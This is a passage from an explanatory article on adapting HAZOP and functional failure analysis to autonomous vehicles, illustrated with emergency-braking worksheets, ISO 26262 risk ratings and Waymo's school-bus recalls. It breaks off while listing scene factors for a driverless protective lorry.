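# Adapting HAZOP and Functional Failure Analysis to Robots and Autonomous Vehicles

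## HAZOP and functional failure analysis in their original form

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method for finding ways a system could do harm or fail to work. A team of engineers divides the design into parts and states each part's design intent, meaning what it is supposed to do. The team then combines guidewords, which are short prompts such as "no", "more" or "late", with the quantities that matter for that part, giving phrases such as "no flow" or "more pressure". Any departure from the design intent is a deviation, whether or not a component has failed. Functional failure analysis (FFA) is a simpler method based on the same idea. An analyst lists the system's functions and asks what happens if each one is absent, unwanted or wrong.

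Engineers use both methods to find hazards early enough to change the design. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, such as loss of braking in a car. A hazardous event is a hazard combined with a situation in which it can hurt someone, such as loss of braking with a lorry stationary in the lane ahead. When engineers find a hazard or a cause of one, they add a derived safety requirement, for instance that the car must warn its driver when brake pressure drops.

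Chemical and aerospace engineers developed HAZOP and functional failure analysis for systems whose correct behaviour someone could write down. Engineers now also apply these methods to autonomous systems, which are robots and vehicles that make decisions in their tasks without direct human control. Many contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than explicit programming. An automated system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate, such as dry motorways in daylight. Engineers need to adapt the methods for such systems, but the changes only make sense to a reader who knows the original procedures.

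### Origins at ICI

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the British chemicals company. In the early 1960s chemical plants were growing quickly, and some of the new ones worked badly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, mentions a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that closed for good within six months of start-up. In 1964 engineers in ICI's Heavy Organic Chemicals Division examined the design of a phenol plant using Method Study, a technique for questioning each step of a task. By 1968 this had grown into a full procedure, which Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell tried on a boiler plant. ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence, gives another motive: ICI had concluded that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team.

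Lawley published the first description of HAZOP in 1974, according to the *HAZOP* entry in Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work. On 1 June that year, an explosion and fire at a caprolactam plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people (*ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996*). The chemical industry began using HAZOP widely after that disaster. The Chemical Industries Association issued a guide in 1977, and the oil, food and water industries later adopted the method. The international standard, IEC 61882, followed in 2001.

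### A HAZOP study step by step

*The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) describes a normal HAZOP team of about six people. The design engineers explain their design and later revise it. Commissioning engineers know what tends to go wrong when a plant first starts up, and operators and maintenance staff ask whether people could run and repair it safely. At least one experienced person with little involvement in the project attends mainly to suggest deviations. A leader runs the meetings, and a recorder takes the minutes and needs to know enough chemistry to follow the discussion.

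Much depends on the leader. Crawley thinks a good leader provokes discussion but never supplies the answer, even when they recognise a problem from an earlier plant, because that could demotivate the team. He also advises stopping when the team tires, even in the middle of a part. Fatigue can set in within five minutes, and further prompting is then probably futile.

The team works from the piping and instrumentation diagram, taking one pipeline or other part at a time. For each part, it writes down the design intent, picks out the parameters that matter, such as flow, pressure, temperature and composition, and then applies the guidewords to each parameter. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists eleven guidewords, adapted from IEC 61882. The first seven are the classic process-plant set, and the other four concern time and order.

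| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a process plant |
|---|---|---|
| No / none | No part of the intent happens, and nothing happens in its place | No forward flow |
| More | A quantity is too large | Pressure too high |
| Less | A quantity is too small | Temperature too low |
| As well as | The whole intent happens, with something in addition | Water or air in the flow |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | One component of a mixture is missing |
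| Reverse | The logical opposite of the intent happens | Flow runs backwards |
| Other than | Something quite different happens instead | The line carries the wrong material |
| Early | Something happens too soon by the clock | A feed valve opens ahead of schedule |
| Late | Something happens too late by the clock | A feed valve closes behind schedule |
| Before | Something happens too soon in a sequence | Heating starts before the tank is full |
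| After | Something happens too late in a sequence | Stirring starts after the reagent has gone in |

Some pairs of parameter and guideword are meaningless, such as "reverse temperature". Crawley complains that study leaders in the 1980s tended to read out every pair, which wasted time. He recommends preparing a matrix of the realistic pairs beforehand.

For each deviation that makes sense, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences, notes the safeguards already in the design and decides whether they are enough. ASEMS gives the example of refuelling a ship at sea. The design intent is to move fuel from a tanker to the ship's tank through the installed pump, at 500 litres a minute and a pressure of at most 3 bar. "No flow" could result from a closed valve on the pump's inlet. The pump would then run dry, which could damage it and leak fuel into the sea, with a fire if there is an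 ignition source. The existing safeguards are the operator's training and a local stop button. The recommendation is to add an automatic cut-out that stops the pump when it loses suction. "Reverse flow" occurs when someone disconnects the hose and fuel siphons back. The only safeguard against a spill is the operator remembering to close a valve first, so the recommendation is to add a non-return valve.

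The "more flow" entry in the worksheet shows that a guideword can prompt people to think of a hazard it doesn't literally describe. The cause listed is a ruptured hose, so the additional fuel goes into the sea. The safeguard is the hose's margin of strength, since it can take 7 bar, and the recommendations concern spill response and firefighting equipment.

A deviation counts as a safety problem only if the team can name both a plausible cause and a hazardous effect. For every other deviation, the team records why the design is acceptable. Older studies often listed only the hazardous deviations. Pumfrey considers this inappropriate for most studies because it leaves no traceable record of the team's reasoning. For each safety problem, the team considers changes to the design, weighs their cost and assigns each action to a named person or group. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the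 team notes the question and moves on. The leader checks afterwards that the work has been done.

This process takes a lot of expert time, and its results depend on choices made before the first meeting. Guiochet points out that the whole study depends on which parameters the team selects, and that there is no systematic way to adapt the guidewords to a new kind of system. The number of deviations can also grow rapidly if the analysts go into too much detail. According to ASEMS, HAZOP focuses on single failures and can miss combinations. Pumfrey is less critical on this point, though, because the team is supposed to consider other factors that could change the effects of the single deviation it starts from.

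### Functional failure analysis

FFA can begin before there are any components to examine, because an analyst needs only a description of what the system is to do. McDermid (2002), in *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis*, calls it perhaps the most widely used technique in aerospace for analysing functional models at this early stage. The analyst identifies the functions, applies three prompts to each, traces the effects up to the level of the whole system and records what the designers should change. The prompts are:

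- function not provided when required (omission);
- function provided when not required (commission);
- function provided incorrectly.

Analysts must interpret each prompt for the function they are studying. Omission is clear for a brake that should respond to a pedal. But Pumfrey notes that for a control loop that repeats many times a second, it could mean one missed cycle, repeated misses or permanent loss, and the effects may differ greatly. Commission has no meaning for a function that must always be present, such as keeping aircraft apart in air traffic control.

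The catch-all prompt "incorrectly" causes the most trouble. It covers wrong timing, incomplete or lopsided action, and unwanted side effects. According to Pumfrey, software analysts commonly took it to mean "wrong value" and so ignored timing. HAZOP's longer list of guide words helps more here, although its "other than" is also a catch-all.

FFA also differs from HAZOP in that the analyst does not investigate causes. A HAZOP team looks for causes and can set aside a deviation that has none, but an FFA analyst has to treat every suggested failure as possible. Pumfrey warns that this can lead to over-engineering.

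In civil aviation the same analysis is called functional hazard assessment. The reference text is ARP 4761, a recommended practice from the engineering body SAE International, and Pumfrey considers its appendix the best published description of FFA. Under ARP 4761 the analyst also takes into account the phase of flight, the weather, loss of warnings to the crew and emergency conditions. The analyst then assigns each failure a severity class and a corresponding target probability.

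*Functional Safety Analysis*, ASEMS's companion page to the Ministry's HAZOP guidance, has an example based on ARP 4761 in which severity depends on both the failure and the situation. The function is to decelerate the aircraft on the ground, and the failure is a loss of that ability without warning to the crew. On landing, the aircraft overruns the runway at high speed, which is catastrophic. During taxiing, the aircraft hits a terminal or a vehicle at low speed, which is classed as major, with a target probability of 1 in 100,000 or better. In another row, the crew has time to choose a more suitable airport and prepare the occupants for an overrun, so the landing case is hazardous instead of catastrophic.

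McDermid calls this kind of analysis judgemental and error-prone, and repeats an estimate that typical analyses identify only 80% of hazards or their high-level causes. He gives no basis for the figure. FFA can also only cover functions that appear in the description. ASEMS warns that if the description leaves out subsidiary or non-obvious functions, the list of hazards may be incomplete.

### HAZOP for software

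In a computer system, the flows between components carry data. Engineers began adapting HAZOP to these flows in the early 1990s, at first with little agreement on the guidewords. One proposal that Pumfrey reviews used "no", "more", "less" and "wrong" for control systems. ICI's version for computers was a checklist of broad questions about matters such as power supply, and Pumfrey judged it unsuitable for detailed analysis.

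The UK Ministry of Defence then sponsored work that led to Defence Standard 00-58, guidance on HAZOP for systems containing programmable electronics. The standard kept the formal team study but applied it to software design notations instead of piping diagrams. Over the same period, Pumfrey developed a closely related method at the University of York, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). He reduced the number of guidewords further and dropped the requirement for a full team at every stage.

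SHARD treats each transmission of information as a service that delivers one piece of data, with a particular value, at a particular time. Five guidewords cover the ways this service can fail.

- Omission: the communication never happens.
- Commission: a communication happens when none should.
- Early: it happens too soon, by the clock or relative to other events.
- Late: it happens too late, in either sense.
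- Value: the data are wrong.

The analyst works back from the system's outputs towards its inputs, so they can describe the effect of a fault inside the software by the output deviation it contributes to, which they have already studied. Pumfrey arrived at the short list by trial and error. His first version split "value" into errors the receiver could detect and errors it could not, and gave each combination of data type and communication protocol its own set of guidewords. He later judged this structure too constraining for the analysts.

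The trials also show how much time a full team can take. In one, Pumfrey led a team of five, himself included, through an aircraft subsystem that handled testing and maintenance data, following the team rules in a draft of 00-58. After two days they had finished seven data flows, three of them nearly identical. Part of the delay came from the setting, since several members could not read the design notation fluently and many questions came up that nobody present could answer. Even so, the team confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis of the same system had not described.

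In a separate trial at British Aerospace Airbus, SHARD cost less than one twenty-fifth of the redevelopment that it could have avoided. Pumfrey calls that figure distorted, because the analysis happened to find a fault that the project had discovered only in rig testing. He concludes more cautiously that SHARD costs about as much as FFA. At the time of the thesis, nobody had used SHARD on a live industrial project.

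Pumfrey also distinguishes the deviations that guidewords suggest from those that can occur. An analyst will suggest some impossible deviations, but will rule out most of them when looking for causes. The analyst will also almost certainly miss some possible deviations, and no later step in the method identifies them.

### The contrast with FMEA

Engineers often confuse FFA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), partly because both produce similar tables and partly because the car industry has called FFA "predictive FMEA" and then shortened that to "FMEA". An FMEA starts with an actual component, and the analyst lists the ways it is known to fail and traces the effects upwards. FFA and HAZOP start with a hypothetical departure from what the system should do, and the analyst need not know which component, if any, could cause it. Some newer methods have other starting points. In System-Theoretic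 Process Analysis (STPA), for example, analysts look for unsafe control actions in a model of the system's control structure.

Pumfrey applies both FFA and FMEA to the same vehicle speed sensor. In the FFA, the function is to supply speed data, and the first failure is that no data arrive. This hardly affects the engine management system, which uses speed only in secondary calculations and checks. It is potentially hazardous for the automatic gearbox, and the analysis yields a requirement to detect the loss and light a warning lamp. The FMEA starts with the physical sensor, which can give no signal, a noisy signal or an intermittent one. With no signal, the calculated speed is always zero, the gearbox may select too low a gear, and the wheels may lock. A noisy signal makes the calculated speed too high, and the engine may stall.

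The FMEA gives details that the FFA could not, but it can be done only after a sensor has been chosen. Pumfrey therefore assigns the methods to different stages of a project. FFA and HAZOP help set the safety requirements, and FMEA later provides evidence that the finished design meets them.

### Emergency braking under both methods

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because its design intent is short. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) detects a stationary obstacle in its lane 40 m ahead. It should brake at 8 m/s² and stop before reaching the obstacle. If the brakes act at once, the stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, so the car stops 15 m short of the obstacle.

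With FFA, the analyst writes down one function, "brake for an obstacle in the vehicle's path", and applies the three prompts. If the function is not provided and the driver does nothing, the car hits the obstacle at 20 m/s after two seconds. If it is provided when not required, the car brakes hard on a clear road and a following car may run into it. If the following car is also travelling at 20 m/s and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard, the two collide unless the gap was at least 30 m. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, use unwanted emergency braking as their example of commission and expect it to lead to a limit on how often the perception system may report objects that are not there.

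That leaves "provided incorrectly", which the analyst has to interpret without guidance. HAZOP gives a team more guidance. The team would take the braking demand from the controller to the brakes, choose deceleration, timing and sequence as parameters, and fill in a worksheet that might include the following rows.

| Parameter and guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard (S) and action (A) |
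|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration, no | No braking | Demand lost on its way to the brakes | Impact at 20 m/s | S: driver can brake. A: monitor the link and warn of its loss |
| Deceleration, less | Below 5 m/s² | Worn brakes, wet road | Collision; at 4 m/s², impact at 8.9 m/s | S: wear warning. A: brake sooner when grip is low |
| Deceleration, part of | Wheels on one side only | Stuck valve | Car swerves out of its lane | S: stability control. A: detect uneven pressure |
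| Deceleration, reverse | Car accelerates | Sign error in software | Impact above 20 m/s | S: none. A: check the demand independently |
| Timing, early | Car brakes while the driver still means to steer round the obstacle | Over-cautious threshold | Possible collision from behind | S: driver can override. A: warn before braking |
| Timing, late | Braking starts more than 0.75 s after detection | Slow processing, slow rise in brake pressure | Collision | S: none. A: limit the total delay |
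| Sequence, before | Brakes release before the car has stopped | Obstacle too close for the sensor to see | Car rolls into the obstacle | S: driver can brake. A: hold the brakes until standstill |

The figure of 0.75 seconds follows from the design intent. At full speed, the car covers 20t metres during a delay of t seconds and then needs 25 m to stop. It avoids the obstacle only if 20t + 25 ≤ 40, so t can be at most 0.75 s. After a delay of one second, only 20 m remain, and the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 20), or about 8.9 m/s. A derived safety requirement might therefore allow half a second between detection and full braking, which the designers would have to divide between the computer and the brakes.

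SHARD's "late" leads to the same row, while its "value" would have to cover "less", "part of" and "reverse". An analyst who took FFA's "incorrectly" to mean a wrong value would miss the delay. An analyst who relied on FMEA might well miss it too, because the delay can occur without any component failing. A controller that waits for several camera images to agree before it brakes is working as designed. The wait is meant to prevent unwanted braking, so shortening it makes late braking less likely but unwanted braking more likely.

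Combinations of deviations remain the weak point. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and full braking, the car stops after 35 m. With no delay and a deceleration of only 6 m/s², it stops after about 33 m. Each deviation is harmless on its own, and a team that assessed them only separately could justifiably record both as acceptable. When both occur, the car needs 43 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

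## Which assumptions of these methods fail for autonomous systems

FFA and HAZOP assume that the design intent is as clear as it is for emergency braking. They also assume that the list of functions is complete, that hazards begin with a failure, that an operator can notice trouble and compensate, and that the system does not change after the team analyses it.

Seward, Bradley and Margrave (1994), in *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots*, reviewed the available methods for a robot excavator that would share a building site with people, with no barrier between them. They thought basic HAZOP was better suited to existing technology. They also saw a weakness in all the methods, because the team must base its decisions on prior knowledge and has little of it for a new kind of machine.

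A system without a driver can be safe when its surroundings are controlled. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Docklands Light Railway, an automated railway in London where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. Such systems have good safety records. Cars on public roads and robots that work beside people in factories operate in much less controlled surroundings, and designers can only partly define the objectives of these systems.

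### Correct behaviour is specified in advance

A HAZOP team can recognise "less flow" because the design specifies how much flow there should be. A person asked to drive from York to London gets no such figures and, as McDermid and colleagues note, works out the details on the way. When a machine drives, its developers have to supply those details.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the "semantic gap" as the difference between the behaviour people want from a system and the behaviour its specification describes. A specification has to make explicit what people want, which is partly unspoken and ambiguous. The paper gives three causes for the gap: the surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe fully, so is the system itself, and the machine takes over decisions that used to need human interpretation, ethical judgement and respect for the law. If a car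 has no backup driver, its specification has to cover every situation, including those in which the car cannot reach a completely safe state.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the problem of specifying what a system should do. Developers collect examples instead of writing rules, but they then have to show that the learned behaviour matches an intent they could not write down. Burton and colleagues describe a learned component that gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

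In January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child near an elementary school during drop-off hours. Waymo reported minor injuries. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution". Investigators can try to judge that afterwards from the facts. A HAZOP team could write "less caution" in its worksheet, but it could not say which speeds or distances counted as less unless someone had already decided how much caution was appropriate. The speed limit gives one figure, but NHTSA's investigation covers more than whether the car obeyed it.

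Manufacturers can reduce the gap by restricting the ODD. Burton and colleagues mention motorway systems that work only on certain stretches, in limited weather and without overtaking. These limits make the specification easier to write, but the car can do less.

### The list of functions is complete

In an ordinary car, the driver performs many functions that no engineer ever had to list. An automated car has to perform them all, but an FFA covers only the functions that someone has written down. In 2026, Waymo recalled software that could let its cars enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. According to NHTSA's recall notice, the remedy will be software that detects and avoids such zones. It is unclear from the notice whether the original software lacked this function or performed it inadequately. If "keep out of closed construction zones" had been on an analyst's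 list, the analyst would have found the hazard by applying the first FFA prompt.

The exact wording of a function matters too, as Waymo's difficulties with school buses show. When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm from its side. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

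Waymo explained the behaviour in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and move off to make room. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

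The recall report does not describe Waymo's own hazard analysis. The findings of an FFA would have depended on how the analyst had defined the function.

| Function on the list | Deviation from the FFA prompts | Does it cover the Atlanta incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles in the vehicle's path | Car hits an obstacle | No. The car steered around the bus |
| Stop for a school bus | Car drives past without stopping | Only if the analyst takes "incorrectly" to include stopping too briefly |
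| Stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or stop arm out | Car passes the bus or moves off too soon | Yes, but without the cause |
| Keep out of the way of priority vehicles | Car moves to make room when it should not | Only if the analyst thinks of a car that is waiting for a school bus |

The car in Atlanta did stop, so "Stop for a school bus" is an inadequate description of the function, although it looks adequate. With the longer version, the analyst would have found the hazard under the first prompt and could have written a requirement to remain stationary. But FFA does not investigate causes, so it would not have led the analyst to the priority-vehicle feature. The two functions also conflict, which is easy to miss when the analyst considers them one at a time.

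Seward and colleagues proposed a method that depends less on the function list. The analysis team would use consequences such as crushing, shearing and trapping as guidewords, then work back to causes with a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to produce an accident. For a robotaxi, the team could start with "car strikes a child". This covers the school bus case even if the list has no function for school buses, but someone on the team still has to think of children crossing in front of a bus.

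### Hazards begin with a failure

Car makers commonly use HAZOP and FFA to meet ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Burton and colleagues point out that this standard covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A malfunction occurs when some part of the vehicle does not do what its designers specified, but an automated car can be dangerous even when every part works as specified.

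Suppose a car drives past a school bus whose red lights are flashing. If a camera cable has broken, the cause is a malfunction. If the camera works but low sun hides the lights, the cause is a performance insufficiency, a technical limit of the system. If the car detects the lights but its rules allow it to go on after a brief stop, the specification itself is insufficient. A better cable would help only in the first case.

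ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), deals with the other two causes. It was issued in preliminary form in 2019 and in full in 2022. It calls both causes functional insufficiencies, and it also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. An insufficiency may do no harm for years until a triggering condition, such as low sun, turns it into hazardous behaviour. Engineers therefore have to look for triggering conditions as well as faults. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover as many of the unknown ones as they can.

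The preliminary version of ISO 21448, available when Burton and colleagues wrote, focused on driver assistance, but the 2022 standard also covers self-driving cars. McDermid and colleagues credit the standard with addressing some of the difficulty of partly defined objectives, but observe that such standards mostly set goals and describe methods only in broad terms. An engineer who accepts ISO 21448 therefore still needs a method for finding the insufficiencies.

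By this classification, the school-bus defect did not involve a malfunction. According to the recall report, the sensors remained fully functional while the cars drove past the buses, so an FMEA of those sensors would not have found the hazard. If the software wrongly judged that the car was blocking the bus, that was a performance insufficiency. The rule that let this judgement override the duty to stay stopped was an insufficiency of specification, and Waymo's remedy reversed it.

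*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes, without including failure in the definition. In one of its examples, a patient's blood sugar rises, and an automatic insulin pump detects the rise correctly but keeps the infusion rate the same. The patient could be harmed even though neither the sensor nor the pump mechanism has failed.

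### An operator can notice and compensate

The older methods rely on people more than their worksheets suggest. In the emergency-braking worksheet, the driver is the only existing safeguard in three of the seven rows, and the refuelling example also relied on the operator's memory. ISO 26262 makes this reliance explicit by having engineers rate each hazardous event partly by how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm.

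People also deal with situations that nobody analysed. Hawkins and colleagues note that traditional systems often rely on a human operator to handle unusual events, whereas an autonomous system has to handle them itself. Burton and colleagues point out that hardware components also have to be more reliable, because a driver can no longer switch the system off when one fails.

The car in Atlanta had no safety operator on board. Waymo's cars can ask remote assistants for information or advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows the danger of listing these assistants as a safeguard, as a HAZOP team might naturally do. The preliminary account is in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

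An empty Waymo car approached a stopped school bus in daylight and clear weather. It was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

The car's first response was correct, and the human answer undid it. A driver in an ordinary car watches the road continuously and can step in unasked, but the agent in Michigan had only one question to answer about a street in Texas. A team that lists a remote agent as a safeguard also has to study what happens when the agent is wrong. A month before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what role remote assistance played around stopped school buses, and what criteria the software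 or the assistant could use to decide to proceed.

### The system stays as it was analysed

A HAZOP describes one version of a design. Engineers at a chemical plant can repeat the relevant part of the study when they replace a pump or change a valve. Waymo can change the behaviour of its whole fleet with a software release, and the school-bus defect appeared after such a release. The priority-vehicle feature had existed without causing the defect before Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' actions. Waymo deployed the new release broadly in mid-September 2025, and the first known incident followed on 22 September.

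A study of the previous release could have been sound when the team finished it. The new release changed prediction, but the hazard appeared in the decision to move off, so a review of only the changed part might have missed it. FFA has an advantage here because "moves off too soon" would have remained a hazard in every release, whereas a HAZOP team in July 2025 might reasonably have dismissed it for lack of a plausible cause.

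Waymo installed its remedy in all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, from January 2026, reports at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

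NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. The immediate cause on 12 January was the remote assistant's answer, which the change to the priority rule could not have corrected. An analyst who had recorded the hazard as "priority feature overrides stop" would have closed it in November, whereas recording it as "car passes a stopped school bus" would have required the analyst to keep looking for other causes.

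Waymo also argues that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do. It told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, that none of the events under investigation involved a collision, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo could be right, but there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the comparison requires a violation rate for each group. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

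A team's assumptions about how pedestrians and drivers will react can become outdated even if the vehicle stays the same. Burton and colleagues expect new forms of city transport to emerge and people to change their behaviour as they get used to automated vehicles.

### How much HAZOP can still reach

Much of this criticism applies more to failure analysis than to HAZOP. A deviation does not need a broken part, so HAZOP can find performance insufficiencies and flaws in the specification, provided that the team states the intent in terms of the outside world.

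For the school bus, the intent could be that the car stays stopped until the red lights are off and the stop arm is retracted. The guideword "part of" suggests that the car stops but does not stay stopped, and "before" suggests that it leaves before the arm retracts. The team then has to ask what could make the car move. The cause could be the priority-vehicle feature, a mistaken remote assistant or a camera that cannot see the lights.

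A software team might instead write the intent as "the car waits while it detects active signals, unless remote assistance confirms that there are none". The car's behaviour on 12 January would have met that intent exactly, so a HAZOP of the decision software would have recorded no deviation. NHTSA's information request avoids this problem by defining the unwanted behaviour independently of the information the car had about the bus. The definition covers passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, is doing so or is finishing, and passing one at any time while its stop arm is out.

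Stating the intent in terms of the outside world removes the assumption that hazards begin with a failure. It also helps when there is no operator, because the team can delete the driver from the safeguards column and examine the remote assistant as a possible cause. It helps only partly with behaviour that nobody can specify in advance. "Take appropriate caution near a school" also describes the outside world, but it doesn't give the team a clear test as "stay stopped until the arm is in" does.

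A better statement of intent does not fix the other two assumptions. Guidewords vary an intent that the team already has, so no guideword applied to "follow the lane" will prompt the team to consider a school bus. The analysis also still goes out of date. A statement of intent may last longer than a description of the software, because the law on school buses changes less often than the code, but the team still has to look for causes again after each relevant release.

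The University of York's Body of Knowledge, a collection of online guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, takes a similar middle position. Its page *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, allows engineers to use FFA and HAZOP but warns that they may need additional guidance, possibly including new guidewords, though it doesn't list any. McDermid and colleagues, also at York, likewise want to supplement the established methods rather than replace them, and mention a modified HAZOP for perception as one example.

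The York page also says that engineers should examine normal behaviour as well as deviations, and that simulation may be necessary to explore it fully. One reason is that a robot working as designed can still behave in ways that people find unusual, and they may respond dangerously even if the behaviour itself is harmless. For example, other drivers may be tempted to overtake an automated car that stops for longer than they expect.

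## Guidewords for driving functions, combined with traffic scenes

ISO 26262 suggests HAZOP as one way to find malfunctions at the start of hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Analysts use the guidewords to list malfunctions, and in later steps they assess how serious each one is. Those steps are harder for a driverless vehicle, because the seriousness of a malfunction depends on what is around the vehicle at the time, and there are very many possible surroundings.

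### Hazard analysis and risk assessment

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) places HARA in the concept phase of a project, before anyone has designed the components. The analysts start from an item definition, which describes the functions, limits and operating conditions of the system under study. They list its possible malfunctions, combine each one with situations the vehicle could be in, and rate every resulting hazardous event on three scales:

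- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 (almost never in this situation) to E4 (very frequently);
- controllability, from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (they can hardly avoid it).

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development has to be. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) derives the level from the sum of the three ratings. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. An event with a lower total, or a zero on any scale, gets no ASIL and is labeled QM, for ordinary quality management. Finally, the analysts write a safety goal for the hazard, such as "unintended steering must be prevented".

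Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, regardless of how often the malfunction occurs. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), the standard's examples range from situations that most drivers meet less than once a year (E1), through a few times a year (E2) and once a month or more (E3), to almost every drive (E4). Analysts can also rate exposure by the share of operating time, which may give a different class. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) warns that the standard's tables of example situations can lead analysts to rate exposure too high.

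An analyst cannot rate "vehicle does not brake" on any of these scales without knowing the situation. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018) explains this with a triangle of three things that every hazard needs: a source of harm, which for a vehicle is mainly its kinetic energy; a target, such as a pedestrian or the occupants of another car; and something that brings the two together, such as a malfunction or driving in conditions outside the design limits. A lorry that fails to brake on an empty road has energy and a malfunction but no target.

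### A lorry without a driver

Bagschik and colleagues first presented their method in 2016, for a lorry that protects road workers on German motorways. The lorry follows a working vehicle along the hard shoulder at about 10 km/h, with nobody on board or supervising it, so that a car straying off the carriageway hits the lorry instead of the workers. It has four operating modes. In Manual Mode, a person drives it to the site. Safe Halt stops it or keeps it stationary. Follow Mode, the main one, keeps it about 100 m behind the working vehicle, and Coupled Mode closes the gap so that both can pass slip roads together.

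The team found the usual methods hard to apply. The vehicle did not yet have the detailed design that an FMEA needs, and there was no field data because it was the first of its type. Standard HAZOP had no guidewords for driving tasks.

They therefore began with a skill graph, a diagram of what the vehicle must be able to do. *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (2021) defines it as a directed graph without loops, in which each node is a skill and each arrow shows that one skill depends on another. In the lorry's graph, "select relevant object" depends on perceiving objects and the edges of the hard shoulder, because the lorry must determine whether an object is in its path. The graph doesn't specify hardware or software, so engineers can draw it early.

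A skill graph makes the function list more complete, because the analyst has to ask what each skill depends on. But someone still has to think of the top-level skills. According to the 2021 paper, no earlier publication on skill graphs had given a structured process for building one.

The next step was to apply an adapted HAZOP to one skill at a time, with a separate set of keywords for each type of skill.

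| Type of skill | Keywords | Example of a malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | no; nonexistent; erroneous; too large; too small | The lorry measures an object as too small |
| Planning | not relevant; relevant … not; conflicting; physically not possible | The planned path has a turn rate the lorry cannot achieve |
| Action | absent; wrong; unattended; too large; too small | The lorry does not brake |

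"Unattended" is probably a slip for "unintended". The gap in "relevant … not" takes a parameter, as in "relevant object not considered". The planning keywords differ most from classic HAZOP because a plan can be wrong in ways that "more" and "less" do not cover. For example, the lorry may respond to an object that has nothing to do with its task.

The team obtained 37 malfunctions from 16 functions. Four or five keywords per function would give at least 64 pairs, even with only one parameter per function, so the team must have dropped or merged many. The paper does not list the rejected pairs, so an outsider cannot check those decisions. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists these keywords in its automotive guidance, but only as a starting point.

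### From 21,312 combinations to 750

A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, the other actors and the vehicle's own state. The team described each scene by a few factors and gave each factor only a few values:

- the type of road edge on the left and right (solid line, dashed line, guardrail or turf);
- the width of the hard shoulder, its curvature and the weather, each either within or outside the design limits;
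- objects on the hard shoulder (none, a solid object such as a car, or a vulnerable one such as a person);
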